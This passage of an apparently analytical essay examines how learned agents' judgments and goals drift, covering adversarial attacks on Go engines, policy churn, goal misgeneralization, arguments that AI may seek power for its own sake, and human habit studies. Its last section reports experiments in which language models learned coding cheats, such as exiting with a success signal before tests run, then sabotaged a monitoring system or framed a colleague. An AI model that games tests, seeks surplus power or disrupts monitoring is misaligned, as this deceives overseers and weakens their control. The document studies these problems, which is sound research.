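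These rates understate how often Leela is wrong, since an engine can be wrong about both positions in the same way. For example, KataGo would probably rate both a ring of stones and its mirror image as safe, and so pass a test that compared them.

Search made Leela more consistent, but with diminishing returns. With a single visit, its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 3.2% of positions. With 400 visits, this happened in 0.03%, about a hundredth as often. Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 visits, reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on their size. At that rate, another hundredfold reduction would take about 160 to 6,000 times more search.

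Results for Stockfish are more encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an earlier test that found contradictions of this kind in Stockfish's evaluations, and a replication that used deeper searches and positions from real games. Stockfish was much more consistent in the replication, and the contradictions disappeared in every position once the search was deep enough. This shows that the evaluations agreed with each other, but not that they were correct.

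Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately, using an algorithm that starts with random positions, keeps those with the largest contradictions, and alters and recombines them. The algorithm examined 50,000 positions at 1,600 visits each and found contradictions larger than 0.75 in 0.09% of them, compared with 0.01% in a random sample of the same size. Two further runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The ninefold gain that the researchers report applies only to these large contradictions, which numbered about five in the random sample. The algorithm found fewer small contradictions than random sampling did.

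In this case, a deliberate search found severe examples of failures that also happen without one. This supports the view that the Go attack is a warning, but the search was far less extensive than the ring attacker's training.

### Repair rates with and without an attacker

In the chess endings, a search of 400 visits corrected 98.5% of the policy's mistakes, whereas KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the ring attacker at ten million visits. This comparison exaggerates the difference between ordinary errors and those an attacker finds, because the chess figure includes the easy errors that the ring attacker's training had already screened out.

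A fairer comparison starts with errors that have survived some search and asks how quickly more search removes them. If *E*₁ errors remain after *n*₁ visits and *E*₂ remain after *n*₂, the rate of repair is

$$b=\frac{\ln(E_1/E_2)}{\ln(n_2/n_1)}$$

Doubling the search halves the number of errors when *b* is 1, and more search makes no difference when *b* is 0. The last two rows use the positions from lost games that Wang and colleagues used to test KataGo.

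| Errors | Increase in visits | Errors before and after | *b* |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Leela, three- and four-piece endings | 400 to 1,600 | 714 to 89 | 1.5 |
| Leela, five-piece ending | 400 to 1,600 | 0.086% to 0.028% | 0.8 |
| Leela, changes above 0.25 after its own move | 400 to 3,200 | 0.2% to 0.03% | 0.9 |
| Leela, changes above 0.05 after its own move | 400 to 3,200 | 19.5% to 6.5% | 0.5 |
| KataGo, traps from the earlier ring attacker | 5,000 to 500,000 | 8 of 10 to 2 of 10 | 0.3 |
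| KataGo, traps from the fully trained ring attacker | 1 million to 1 billion | 5 of 5 to 5 of 5 | 0 |

The errors that nobody hunted for disappear faster in every row. This fits the idea that attackers select errors that search cannot repair, and it supports the view that the Go attack makes deliberation look worse than it usually is. But the samples of traps are tiny, and the rows differ in game, engine and amount of search as well as in whether there was an attacker.

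KataGo's results on the Go puzzles show how much those other differences matter. Nobody trained an opponent to find these positions, and Berlekamp and Wolfe published them more than 20 years before KataGo existed. More search still brought no steady improvement, so the remaining errors were about as hard to remove with search as those in the ring attack. Errors that persist under more search therefore need not come from an attack. The puzzles probably overstate how often KataGo makes such errors in normal games, because they are hard for people too and half a point decides every one of them.

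The chess endings are also unrepresentative in other ways. They are short, with few pieces and few legal moves, and search can often reach a clear result. A tablebase also counts every position once, whether it comes up in thousands of games or in none. An engine's error rate in real endgames could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the list, depending on which positions it tends to reach. The ideal comparison would check positions from KataGo's own games against exact answers, but no solver can handle the middle of a game of Go.

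How quickly search repairs an error seems to depend more on how soon the value estimates become reliable along the lines it follows than on how the error was found. The estimates become reliable after a few moves in most of the chess endings, but not in the ring attack or the hardest Go puzzles. An agent's judgments about everyday means, such as whether a tool works, may resemble the chess endings, because the consequences appear quickly and clearly. Its judgments about how much money or influence is worth having are more like the Go puzzles, because the options often differ only slightly.

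## Blind spots that come and go during ordinary training

The error rates measured so far come from networks that had stopped learning, so they can't show whether an engine's errors stay in the same places as training continues. Testing that requires comparing checkpoints.

### Attacks on different checkpoints

KataGo's developer releases its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues could train an attacker against one checkpoint and test it on another. They trained one attacker against the June 2022 network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each attacker did better against the network it had trained on, however much search that network used. The attacker trained on the June 2022 network did worse against the earlier checkpoint even though that checkpoint was the weaker player.

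The pass attacker changed in the same way as it trained against later checkpoints. By the time it was beating the June 2022 network in nearly every game, its win rate against the earlier checkpoint had fallen to about 22%. Yet the earlier checkpoint lost every game to an opponent playing random legal moves, while the June 2022 network usually beat that opponent. So the earlier network was more vulnerable to one attack and less vulnerable to another. An attacker had to find these weaknesses, but nobody was attacking KataGo during the training between the two networks.

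This comparison has two problems as evidence of drift. KataGo switched to a larger network between the two checkpoints, so some of the difference may come from size rather than further training. An attacker also learns its victim's habits, not only its misjudgments, so it may lose to another network simply because that network replies differently.

Something like that seems to have happened with a much earlier and smaller checkpoint. The ring attacker won many games against it at first, but fewer once the attacker began to trap large groups of stones. The Go expert on the team did not think the checkpoint judged these traps any better than later networks did. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. If that is right, the checkpoint already had the misjudgment, and later training removed a cautious habit that had been hiding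 it. An AI's bad judgment about money could likewise have little effect for a long time, until the AI became more confident.

Ordinary training changed some of KataGo's weaknesses but hardly affected the most serious one, the ring weakness. The finished attacker, trained against the June 2022 network, also beat the KataGo checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training. A larger network from December 2022, the last before the developer added ring positions, lost all 50 games at 200 visits per move. Wang and colleagues looked inside seven checkpoints that had only ordinary training, and all of them responded to a ring position in much the same way.

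### A ladder that a later network misread

In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them, so the stones run diagonally across the board. A ladder can last dozens of moves, and a single stone on the far side may determine whether the stones escape. Go networks have so much trouble with ladders that KataGo runs a separate program to work them out and gives the network the answer as part of its input.

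In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a forum user, sunshower (2021), reported a ladder that a newer KataGo network got wrong, although the final network of the previous training run had no trouble with it. The position came from a game around June 2021 between KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero. KataGo chose a losing move that relied on a ladder that does not work. Six months later, the highest-rated network of that size still recommended the move after more than 500,000 playouts, which are roughly the same as visits.

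This is the clearest case of drift in Go. The newer networks came from a run that started from the older run's strongest checkpoints, so they had probably lost a correct judgment during training. There was also no attacker, since Leela Zero had not trained against KataGo and sunshower was only playing the two engines against each other.

KataGo's developer called it "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading" of a deep tactic, and offered to consider the position for training. On that view, the network had lost the answer to one hard problem rather than come to misjudge a whole class of positions. This distinction matters less for drift than for an attack, because an attacker needs a class of positions it can reach reliably, while an agent can lose correct judgments one case at a time.

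This case can't show how often this happens. Sunshower noticed the position because KataGo got it wrong, and training may have fixed many other ladders in the same period. A fair estimate would require testing every checkpoint on the same large sample of positions and counting the changes in both directions. The chess endgame tests came close to this and found far fewer errors in later networks, but total errors can fall even when some positions go from right to wrong.

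### The flying dagger

The flying dagger is a corner opening pattern that Go players associate with the professional Mi Yuting. It has many long variations, some of which require strange-looking moves to avoid a disadvantage. KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), described some of these lines as "outright blind spots" for engines that train without help. To help KataGo, he added a large collection of the variations to its training.

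Tseng and colleagues did not include those positions when they trained their transformer engine, and the weakness seems to have come back. *Vision transformer*, a web page that accompanies their work, describes two games against the professional Ryan Li. In the first, Li started the flying dagger at move 8. Despite searching 65,536 visits per move, the engine played several slightly inferior moves and then made larger mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38. Li had a considerable advantage by move 61 and won. He agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch, declined to start it when the engine's play gave him a chance, and lost by four points.

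Li used a known weakness of Go engines, whether or not he chose it for that reason, but he did not need a program to find it. The engine's offer in the rematch also suggests that the pattern comes up in ordinary play. However, the weakness appears in two separately trained networks, so it isn't drift within either of them. It suggests that self-play tends to leave the same gap each time, and that a manual correction lasts only as long as developers keep including it.

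The flying dagger also appeared in a human win over KataGo in July 2026, but there it apparently did not expose a weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 with a handicap of two extra stones, worth about 18 points. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he chose the flying dagger in the second game to leave as little open board as possible, so that KataGo would have less room to catch up, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo started the sequence. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board, and he won the game by 4.5 points. Neither report describes an error by KataGo in the opening.

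According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin studied KataGo for months and thought its weakness was that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. His win is weak evidence about blind spots, because he was looking for a way to protect a lead, whereas the ring attacker looked for positions that KataGo misjudged.

Lee Sedol did less searching for weaknesses than the ring attacker, which trained on about a million games, and probably less than Shin. He had played that version of AlphaGo only three times before the fourth game of their match, when he played his 78th move. His win shows that a strong player can expose a serious error with very little practice against the engine. It doesn't show whether training had introduced the error, which would require comparing earlier versions of AlphaGo in the same position.

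### How one update changes judgments elsewhere

Judgments can come and go even when training concentrates on them. On the trading firm Jane Street's blog, KataGo's developer describes training it for a week on a famously difficult Go problem from a 1713 collection. About 70% of the practice games started from the problem or its variations. KataGo kept switching between solutions that human analysts already knew, and it rediscovered one of the strangest moves only in the last few days. These observations were informal, but other researchers have measured the same kind of instability in video games.

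Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each possible action and usually taking the highest. They compared the policy before an update, π, with the policy after it, π′, and measured the average change:

$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big|\right]$$

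Here *s* is a situation drawn from the agent's experience and *a* is an action. If each policy picks a single action in each situation, the result is the share of situations in which that action changed.

Each update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for one type of agent, which learned from only 32 recorded moments of play per update, and in about 6% for another. The researchers called this *policy churn*. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of an agent's preferences, the median answer was 1,000. The rate was still about 5% per update late in training, when performance had stopped improving.

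It happens because the same weights produce every estimate. Suppose an agent updates its estimate *Q* for action *a* in situation *s*. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the approximate effect on its estimate for another action *ā* in a situation *s̄* that was not part of the update. With the size of the training step, α, written out, it is

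$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\approx\alpha\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta(s,a)$$

The last factor, δ, is the error that the update is correcting. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights θ. The formula doesn't depend on whether the estimate for *s̄* was already right, so the update can make a correct estimate wrong.

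Tang and Berseth also found that these side effects can build on each other. A disturbed value estimate changes the policy, which changes the targets for the next value estimates. They reduced the problem by penalizing changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch of data, which improved learning in a range of tasks. Such a penalty should protect both correct and mistaken judgments from accidental change.

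A high rate of churn doesn't always mean drift, because an agent whose preference flips back and forth between two actions may end up where it started. A flip also requires little change in judgment if the two actions had nearly equal values, and Schaul and colleagues found less churn when they used a method that widens the gaps between values. They saw no large churn in a preliminary test on a classifier of handwritten digits, which changed its label for the average image only about ten times during training. KataGo's policy learns to match the results of search, which is more like learning from labelled examples, so the Atari figures may be far too high for it. Still, they show that training can keep altering an agent's preferences long after its score has stopped changing.

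### Why some changes go uncorrected

Over around ten million updates, an agent of the first type changes its preferred action in each situation about a million times on average. Schaul and colleagues explain that it can still play well because many different policies earn the same reward. A character in mid-fall lands in the same place whichever way the player pushes the joystick, and going up and then left may be as good as going left and then up. Training can move an agent from one of these policies to another without any loss of reward that would move it back.

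Changes that do reduce reward can also persist if the reduction never shows up during training. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Atari games, then made an exact copy of it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, while the copy trained on records of the original's games. The copy began with the original's skill, but in all except the easiest games its performance rapidly collapsed.

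The original rarely took actions it rated as bad, so the records contained little to correct the copy's estimates of those actions. Some estimates rose too high, and the copy chose the overrated actions when the researchers tested it. Even then, its estimates could stay accurate for the situations in the records. Training the copy longer on the same data did not help, and in a related experiment, more updates made the results worse.

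An agent that learns from its own mistakes does much better. In another version, two agents started from different random weights, and one learned mainly from the other's games. Its performance improved substantially when 10 to 20% of its data came from its own play, and the gap between the two agents disappeared when half did. This supports the argument that ordinary training corrects drift in situations the agent meets. The copy could not learn from anything it tried, which also explains why neglect led to overestimates here and not to the underestimates that the hot stove effect predicts.

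### From judgments to values

A means that has become an end may escape correction even when an agent learns entirely from its own experience. Suppose an agent estimates how good a situation is by adding a weight *m* if it has money and a weight *f* if it has food. In training, money and food always come together, and having both earns a reward of 1. The agent's error is then

$$(1-m-f)^2$$

An agent with *m* = 0 and *f* = 1 values only food, but *m* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4 predict the reward just as well. If unrelated updates disturb the weights, training will restore their sum but not the division between them. In the earlier model of random disturbances, occasional checks limited the typical error. Here nothing checks the division, so the error keeps growing, reaching about *s*√*t* after *t* disturbances of typical size *s*.

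The division can also shift in a consistent direction. Many systems, including AlphaZero, add a small penalty for large weights. With a penalty of *c*(*m*² + *f*²), the combined error is smallest when both weights equal 1/(2 + *c*), or about half. Training would then slowly move about half of the value from food to money, even without random noise or an attacker.

This example only illustrates how a value could drift. If the agent regularly met situations with money and no food, the lower reward would correct the weights. The agent also still has an outside reward, so its liking for money is a mistaken estimate until it starts judging its plans by the estimate itself.

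KataGo's standard can't drift like this, because the rules of Go set it. So the ladder and the Atari experiments show that ordinary training can spoil a correct judgment, but not that an agent's ends drift in the same way. Ends could be less stable than judgments, since an agent may never get feedback that an end is wrong. They could also be more stable, because an end that guides thousands of different decisions is hard to change without losing reward in some of them. If so, the ends most likely to drift are those that training never separates from the means of achieving them.

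## Experiments in which a means is pursued after it stops serving its end

### Keys and chests

In the example of money and food, training rewarded the two together, so it gave the agent no evidence of which one mattered. Matthew Barnett proposed a video game with a similar structure in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and locked chests. It picks up any key it reaches and opens any chest it reaches while holding a key, which uses up the key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys.

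The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so the agent should collect all five. An agent that pursued keys for their own sake would also collect all five, and it would earn nearly the same reward as long as it opened chests along the way. The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Only opening chests still earned reward, so half the keys were useless.

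The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that it had learned to gather keys, and to visit chests only occasionally. They suggest that this was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned a reward. They describe the behaviour without counting the surplus keys, so the size of the effect is unclear.

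Even if training had included mazes with surplus keys, it would have corrected the agent only weakly. In this experiment, a reward loses 0.1% of its value with each step of delay, so a 50-step detour to pick up useless keys lowers the value of the agent's remaining rewards by only about 5%.

The agent could not deliberate because its network chose each move directly from the current screen, without search or memory of earlier screens. A search that looked ahead to the end of the maze and counted opened chests would have shown that the surplus keys opened nothing. But a shorter search would have had to rely on a value estimate from the same training, and that estimate can also be wrong.

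Langosco and colleagues found such an error in another game, *CoinRun*, where the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The network's value estimate was highest near the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the policy had learned to go right, while the value estimate had learned to favour the wall. A search guided by that estimate might have stopped the agent at the wall, but it would still have missed any coin too far away for the search to reach.

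Deliberation does not always prevent this kind of distraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a language model still picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs, even though it reasoned before each move.

The keys-and-chests experiment is good evidence that a learned tendency can outlast its purpose without anyone attacking the agent. It is weaker evidence that the agent's end has changed. The agent may have come to want keys, or it may only expect, mistakenly but from long experience, that a key will lead to an open chest. Either would produce the same behaviour.

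### How often training must separate a means from its end

The agent failed only after conditions changed, so a few surplus keys in training might prevent the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They rebuilt the game so that most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. Both kinds of maze gave the agent the correct reward. The researchers varied the share with surplus keys from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also ran comparisons with no such mazes and with only such mazes.

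With ordinary training, the agent performed poorly in mazes with surplus keys until such mazes made up about 10% of its training. The share needed depends on the task. In another game, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, separating the cheese from the dish in 1% of the mazes was enough. In *CoinRun*, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels.

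The failure can therefore appear even in situations the agent was trained on. When 1% of the training mazes had surplus keys, the agent met such mazes regularly, received the correct reward in them and still handled them badly. This supports the prediction that errors last longest in the situations that are tested least in training. The error did little harm while those mazes were rare, but much more once they became common.

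Training can leave this behavior uncorrected because it lowers the average score very little when surplus keys are rare. Suppose scores in every maze run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the mazes have surplus keys. An agent that plays perfectly in the ordinary mazes and scores nothing in the others loses at most α on average. When α is 1% or less, training to within 1% of the best possible average does not rule out such an agent.

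Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training mazes by *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ is a particular maze, and *V*(π; θ) is the average return that policy π earns in it. The first term is the most that any policy could earn in that maze. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in the mazes that separate the two goals, so a program that keeps selecting mazes with high regret will make those rare mazes common in training. The researchers prove that if training brings an agent's worst regret close to the minimum, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available mazes.

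In practice, the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, the most flexible version of their method prevented the failure at every nonzero share they tested, even one in 100,000. When they instead used the best score the agent had achieved so far, the same version did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates for those mazes were too low and made poor results look unavoidable.

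This method uses a program to search for an agent's failures, much as an attack does, and training then corrects them. KataGo's developer did something similar by hand when he added ring positions to its practice games. But the method requires a reward that stays correct in unusual cases and some idea of how well an agent could do. Nobody can reliably supply either for judgments about how much money or influence is worth having.

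### How a slightly wrong reward can cause a severe failure

An agent that overvalues keys mostly wastes time. Overvaluing a means does much more damage in the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, where a faulty reward keeps the agent in an unpleasant state between a waiting state and the goal.

The researchers describe the fault as a mixture. Each state has a true reward *r*, which the agent should receive for being there. It also has a value *V*, which measures how good the future looks from there if the agent acts in the best way. Leaving aside the choice of units and zero point, the faulty reward is

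$$\hat r(s)=(1-\beta)\,r(s)+\beta\,V(s)$$

The number β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. If β is 0, the reward is correct, and if β is 1, the agent gets the whole value of a state as its reward for being there.

Suppose again that the goal reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state each turn. The true rewards of the waiting, intermediate and goal states are 0, −1 and 100, and their values relative to the waiting state are 0, 97.1 and 99.0. The intermediate state has the lowest reward but nearly the highest value, because the agent waits a hundred turns on average to reach it and is then only one step from the goal. Even a small part of that value outweighs the −1 reward for being there.

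With β at 1%, the faulty reward for the intermediate state is about −0.02, and the agent behaves perfectly. With β at 3%, that reward rises to about 1.94. Moving through all three states now averages only about 1.00 per turn under the faulty reward, so the agent stays in the intermediate state. At a β of about 2%, a slight loss of accuracy in the reward switches the agent from the best possible behaviour to the worst.

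The formulas that Marklund and colleagues derive also show how much this depends on the environment:

| Goal reward | Chance of leaving the waiting state each turn | β at which the agent gets stuck |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 50% | 58% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 69% |

Slight confusion is disastrous only when the agent cannot reach the rewarding state often but can often occupy another state that has a high value and a reward well below average. If the agent can return to the goal quickly, it earns more by doing so than by staying in the other state, even under the faulty reward.

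Keys and chests does not fully meet the second condition, because the agent can pick up each key only once and eventually runs out. The keys in the corner display are an exception, since the agent can chase them for as long as the game lasts. Money fits the condition better, because an agent can often keep acquiring it. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, and the therapist can repeat it indefinitely, but a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward.

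The agent in the model already plans perfectly, but it judges its plans by the faulty reward, so more deliberation would not help. The failure also does not require a change in conditions, because it occurs in the environment for which the agent optimized its behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues also explain how an ordinary training method could create the confusion. Developers often show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. A sensible person will consider both what happens in each clip and where it leaves the agent, but the usual method assumes that people consider only the rewards within the clips.

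Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step, with one ending in state *a* and the other in state *b*. If people choose according to value, they prefer the first clip with probability σ(*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)), where the function σ converts a difference into a probability. The method tries to reproduce these choices using σ(*r̂*(*a*) − *r̂*(*b*)). Given enough comparisons, it will find that

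$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=V(a)-V(b)$$

The learned reward is then the value, apart from a constant, so β is 1. With longer clips, the result is a mixture of reward and value. This can happen even when people understand the environment and answer honestly. A means can therefore become an end in the reward without anyone intending it. However, the proof does not show that an agent with a correct reward would develop the same confusion.

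In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that learned to steer a bicycle and was rewarded for getting closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting the reward on each approach. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful, though. A year later, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a way to do it without changing which policy is best. The agent gains a reward as it approaches the goal and loses the same amount when it moves away, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

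### Whether power can become an end through reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Intrinsic power seeking* that an agent may come to want power for its own sake just from being rewarded for completing tasks. Many tasks require the agent to gain money, computing power or access, so training will repeatedly reinforce the actions that gain them. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that this will strengthen a tendency to seek power for its own sake, not only as part of a plan. Such an agent might keep reserving more computing power than its task needs.

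Turner predicts from this that AI agents should be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. Turner also predicts that agents should seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that do not seem to be part of any larger plan.

The strongest reply came from the essayist Gwern, who would expect both from a capable agent that treats power only as a means. Such an agent faces many kinds of task and can't foresee every problem, so it is sensible for it to keep some savings or spare computing power, much like buying insurance, even if it can't say what the reserve is for. Gwern added that every agent must stop deliberating at some level. A muscle contracts in response to a signal, without any reasoning, yet the movement still serves a purpose. Part of a network might likewise push for power automatically and still carry out a sensible plan.

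Another commenter paraphrased Turner's answer as a prediction that the agent as a whole would want power, even without a broader plan that called for it, and not as a claim that parts of the network are small agents with their own desires. A different commenter still thought this sounded like using power as a means, with the agent seeking too much of it because seeking power had worked so often before.

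The last commenter describes an agent with a mistaken estimate of how useful power is, whereas Turner predicts an agent that wants power for its own sake. Gwern's reply works well against Turner's predictions, because either kind of agent could fulfil them, but it does not show that power will remain only a means. A better test would give an agent convincing evidence that more power would not help with its present task or with anything else it wants. An agent with a mistaken estimate should stop acquiring power once it takes in the evidence, but an agent that wants power for its own sake should continue.

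The keys-and-chests experiment supports part of Turner's argument, since an agent rewarded only for opening chests still learned to pursue keys. The later experiments suggest that an agent can learn when to stop if a large enough share of its training tasks penalize needless acquisition. Turner's argument is therefore strongest where acquiring spare money or computing power carries no penalty for the agent.

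### When food loses its worth

Psychologists have long used a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, on animals. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, perhaps by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn from new results. If the rat presses because it expects food and wants it, it should now press less, but if it presses from habit, it should carry on much as before.

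According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), many studies have produced habits in healthy rats by giving them more practice than they need to learn the response. So practice in a stable situation is enough to make a cached response outlast its purpose, although the failure shows only after the experimenter changes the food's value.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential explanation in 2005, in which two systems in the brain compete to choose actions. As *Models of morality* describes them, one plans ahead and the other relies on cached values. Only the planning system can take into account that the food has become unattractive. In the 2005 account, the brain uses whichever system's estimate is less uncertain.

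A small example shows how practice could shift control from one system to the other. Suppose the uncertainty of the cached value, measured as a variance, is 1/*n* after *n* experiences. The planning system learns faster from each experience, but complicated planning always adds some error, so its variance is 0.1/*n* + 0.01. After 10 experiences, the variances are 0.1 for the cached value and 0.02 for planning, and the brain should plan. The two are equal when

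$$\frac1n=\frac{0.1}{n}+0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=90$$

After 1,000 experiences, the cached value has a variance of 0.001, while the estimate from planning still has a variance of about 0.01, so the brain relies on the cached value. If the food then becomes unattractive, the cached value is wrong, but its calculated uncertainty stays low because it is based on past experience. On this account, the rat could have got the right answer by deliberating, but it relied on the cached value instead.

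A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants has an outdated judgment about pressing the lever, but it has not come to value the food as an end. Devaluation experiments therefore show that cached values can persist after they stop serving their purpose, which is less than Turner's argument requires.

### Whether people form habits in the same way

Psychologists have found it much harder to produce habits in people this way. De Wit and colleagues point out that there is no comparable body of experiments on people, and they report five failed attempts of their own.

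One earlier experiment, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, seemed to show that longer training made people respond more habitually. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes several later attempts to repeat the result, which found about the same amount of habitual behaviour after short and long training.

Two of the teams suggested that people may form the habit so quickly that short training produces it at full strength. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that much of this behaviour may not have been habitual. The usual experiment reduces the worth of a snack by having people eat a lot of it. But experimenters can't force people to eat, some people are embarrassed about overeating, and participants may misunderstand the purpose of the task. Someone who still wants the snack, or thinks they are supposed to keep earning it, has a reason to continue. When the researchers replaced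 food with money to avoid these problems, longer training again made no difference.

Another kind of test provides the reward whether or not the person acts, so the action becomes pointless while the reward stays attractive. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) also reports no effect of extra practice on this test after three days of training. The researchers think the test was not sensitive enough, partly because other experiments have detected habits within three days by measuring response times.

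Response times also provide the clearest evidence about deliberation. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants learned two sets of responses and then had to switch between them. When they answered after about half a second to a second, those who had practised one set extensively were more likely to be drawn to it than those who had practised it moderately. When they took about 2.5 to 3 seconds, the difference largely disappeared. So extra practice created a habit, but a couple of seconds was usually enough to override it.

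These habits resemble a wrong prior in a Go or chess engine. The practised response comes to mind first, and a little deliberation replaces it, much as a few visits of search corrected Leela's preference for safe moves. But correction was easier for the participants than for many real agents, because they knew the current task and had no reason to defend the old response. The experiments also involved simple responses that people had practised for days at most, so they provide little evidence about whether someone who has pursued money for decades would stop wanting it after thinking for longer.

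### When a large loss stops people from looking further

More time helps only if people use it to consider the right possibilities. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people plan a series of choices with gains and losses. The participants tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss, even when stopping was overwhelmingly counterproductive.

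Suppose one path begins with a loss of 70 and continues with gains of 140 and 20, for a total of 90. Another path loses 20 overall, without any large loss. The first path is much better, but a person who stops at the first loss will rate it at −70 and choose the second. If *p* is the chance that the person stops there, the first path's average rating is

$$-70+(1-p)\times160$$

This falls below −20 when *p* is greater than about 69%. On average, someone who stops that often will rate the better path as the worse one.

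Huys and colleagues found that this pruning went beyond a general dislike of losses. In the example, even a person who counts losses double will choose correctly if they consider both paths in full, because they will rate the first at 20 and the second at −40. They attribute the pruning to a Pavlovian response, an automatic reaction that makes people and animals approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones, including, in this case, a line of thought.

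The participants deliberated, but an automatic response determined where they stopped. The mistake appeared without any change to the rules or rewards after training. This is the closest human parallel to a policy that steers search away from a good move. The human version may be harder to overcome, because KataGo's search formula gradually gives neglected moves a larger bonus, whereas a person who has abandoned a line of thought may never return to it.

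Pruning supports the idea that errors persist where there is least search, but it mainly explains why people undervalue options that begin badly. It would not by itself make them overvalue money, though it could make them act as if money had become an end. An agent that always stops thinking through a plan when it reaches a large immediate loss will reject plans that begin by spending most of its savings or giving up its access. It will therefore hold on to its money and access even if it wants them only for what they bring. If someone then persuades it to think one such plan through to the end, it should change its mind, whereas an agent that values money for its own sake would still count the lost savings against the plan.

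## Language models: drift in training and correction by reasoning

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a large collection of text (pretraining) and then on examples of good answers (finetuning). Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct. The leading models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

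*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that several Llama and Qwen models expressed during the later stages of training. Finetuning generally set those values, and training on people's preferences rarely changed them afterwards. Reinforcement learning on tasks may have a larger effect, because it lets a model discover behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

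In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a case in which this happened. As Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the set-up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the Anthropic researchers first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat ends the program with a success signal before the tests can run, and another makes every comparison return equal.

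Models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated tests, including some that gave them a chance to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The invented documents alone had not made the models misaligned, so the change seems to have come from the reinforcement learning. Nobody was attacking the models, although the researchers had made the cheats easy to find.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and got weaker results. Most of their models learned to cheat even when instructed not to, but the cheating did not reliably spread into wider misbehaviour. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but its rates on the other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly toward misalignment. In another version of the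 experiment, the largest model became less misaligned.

### Where the misalignment remains

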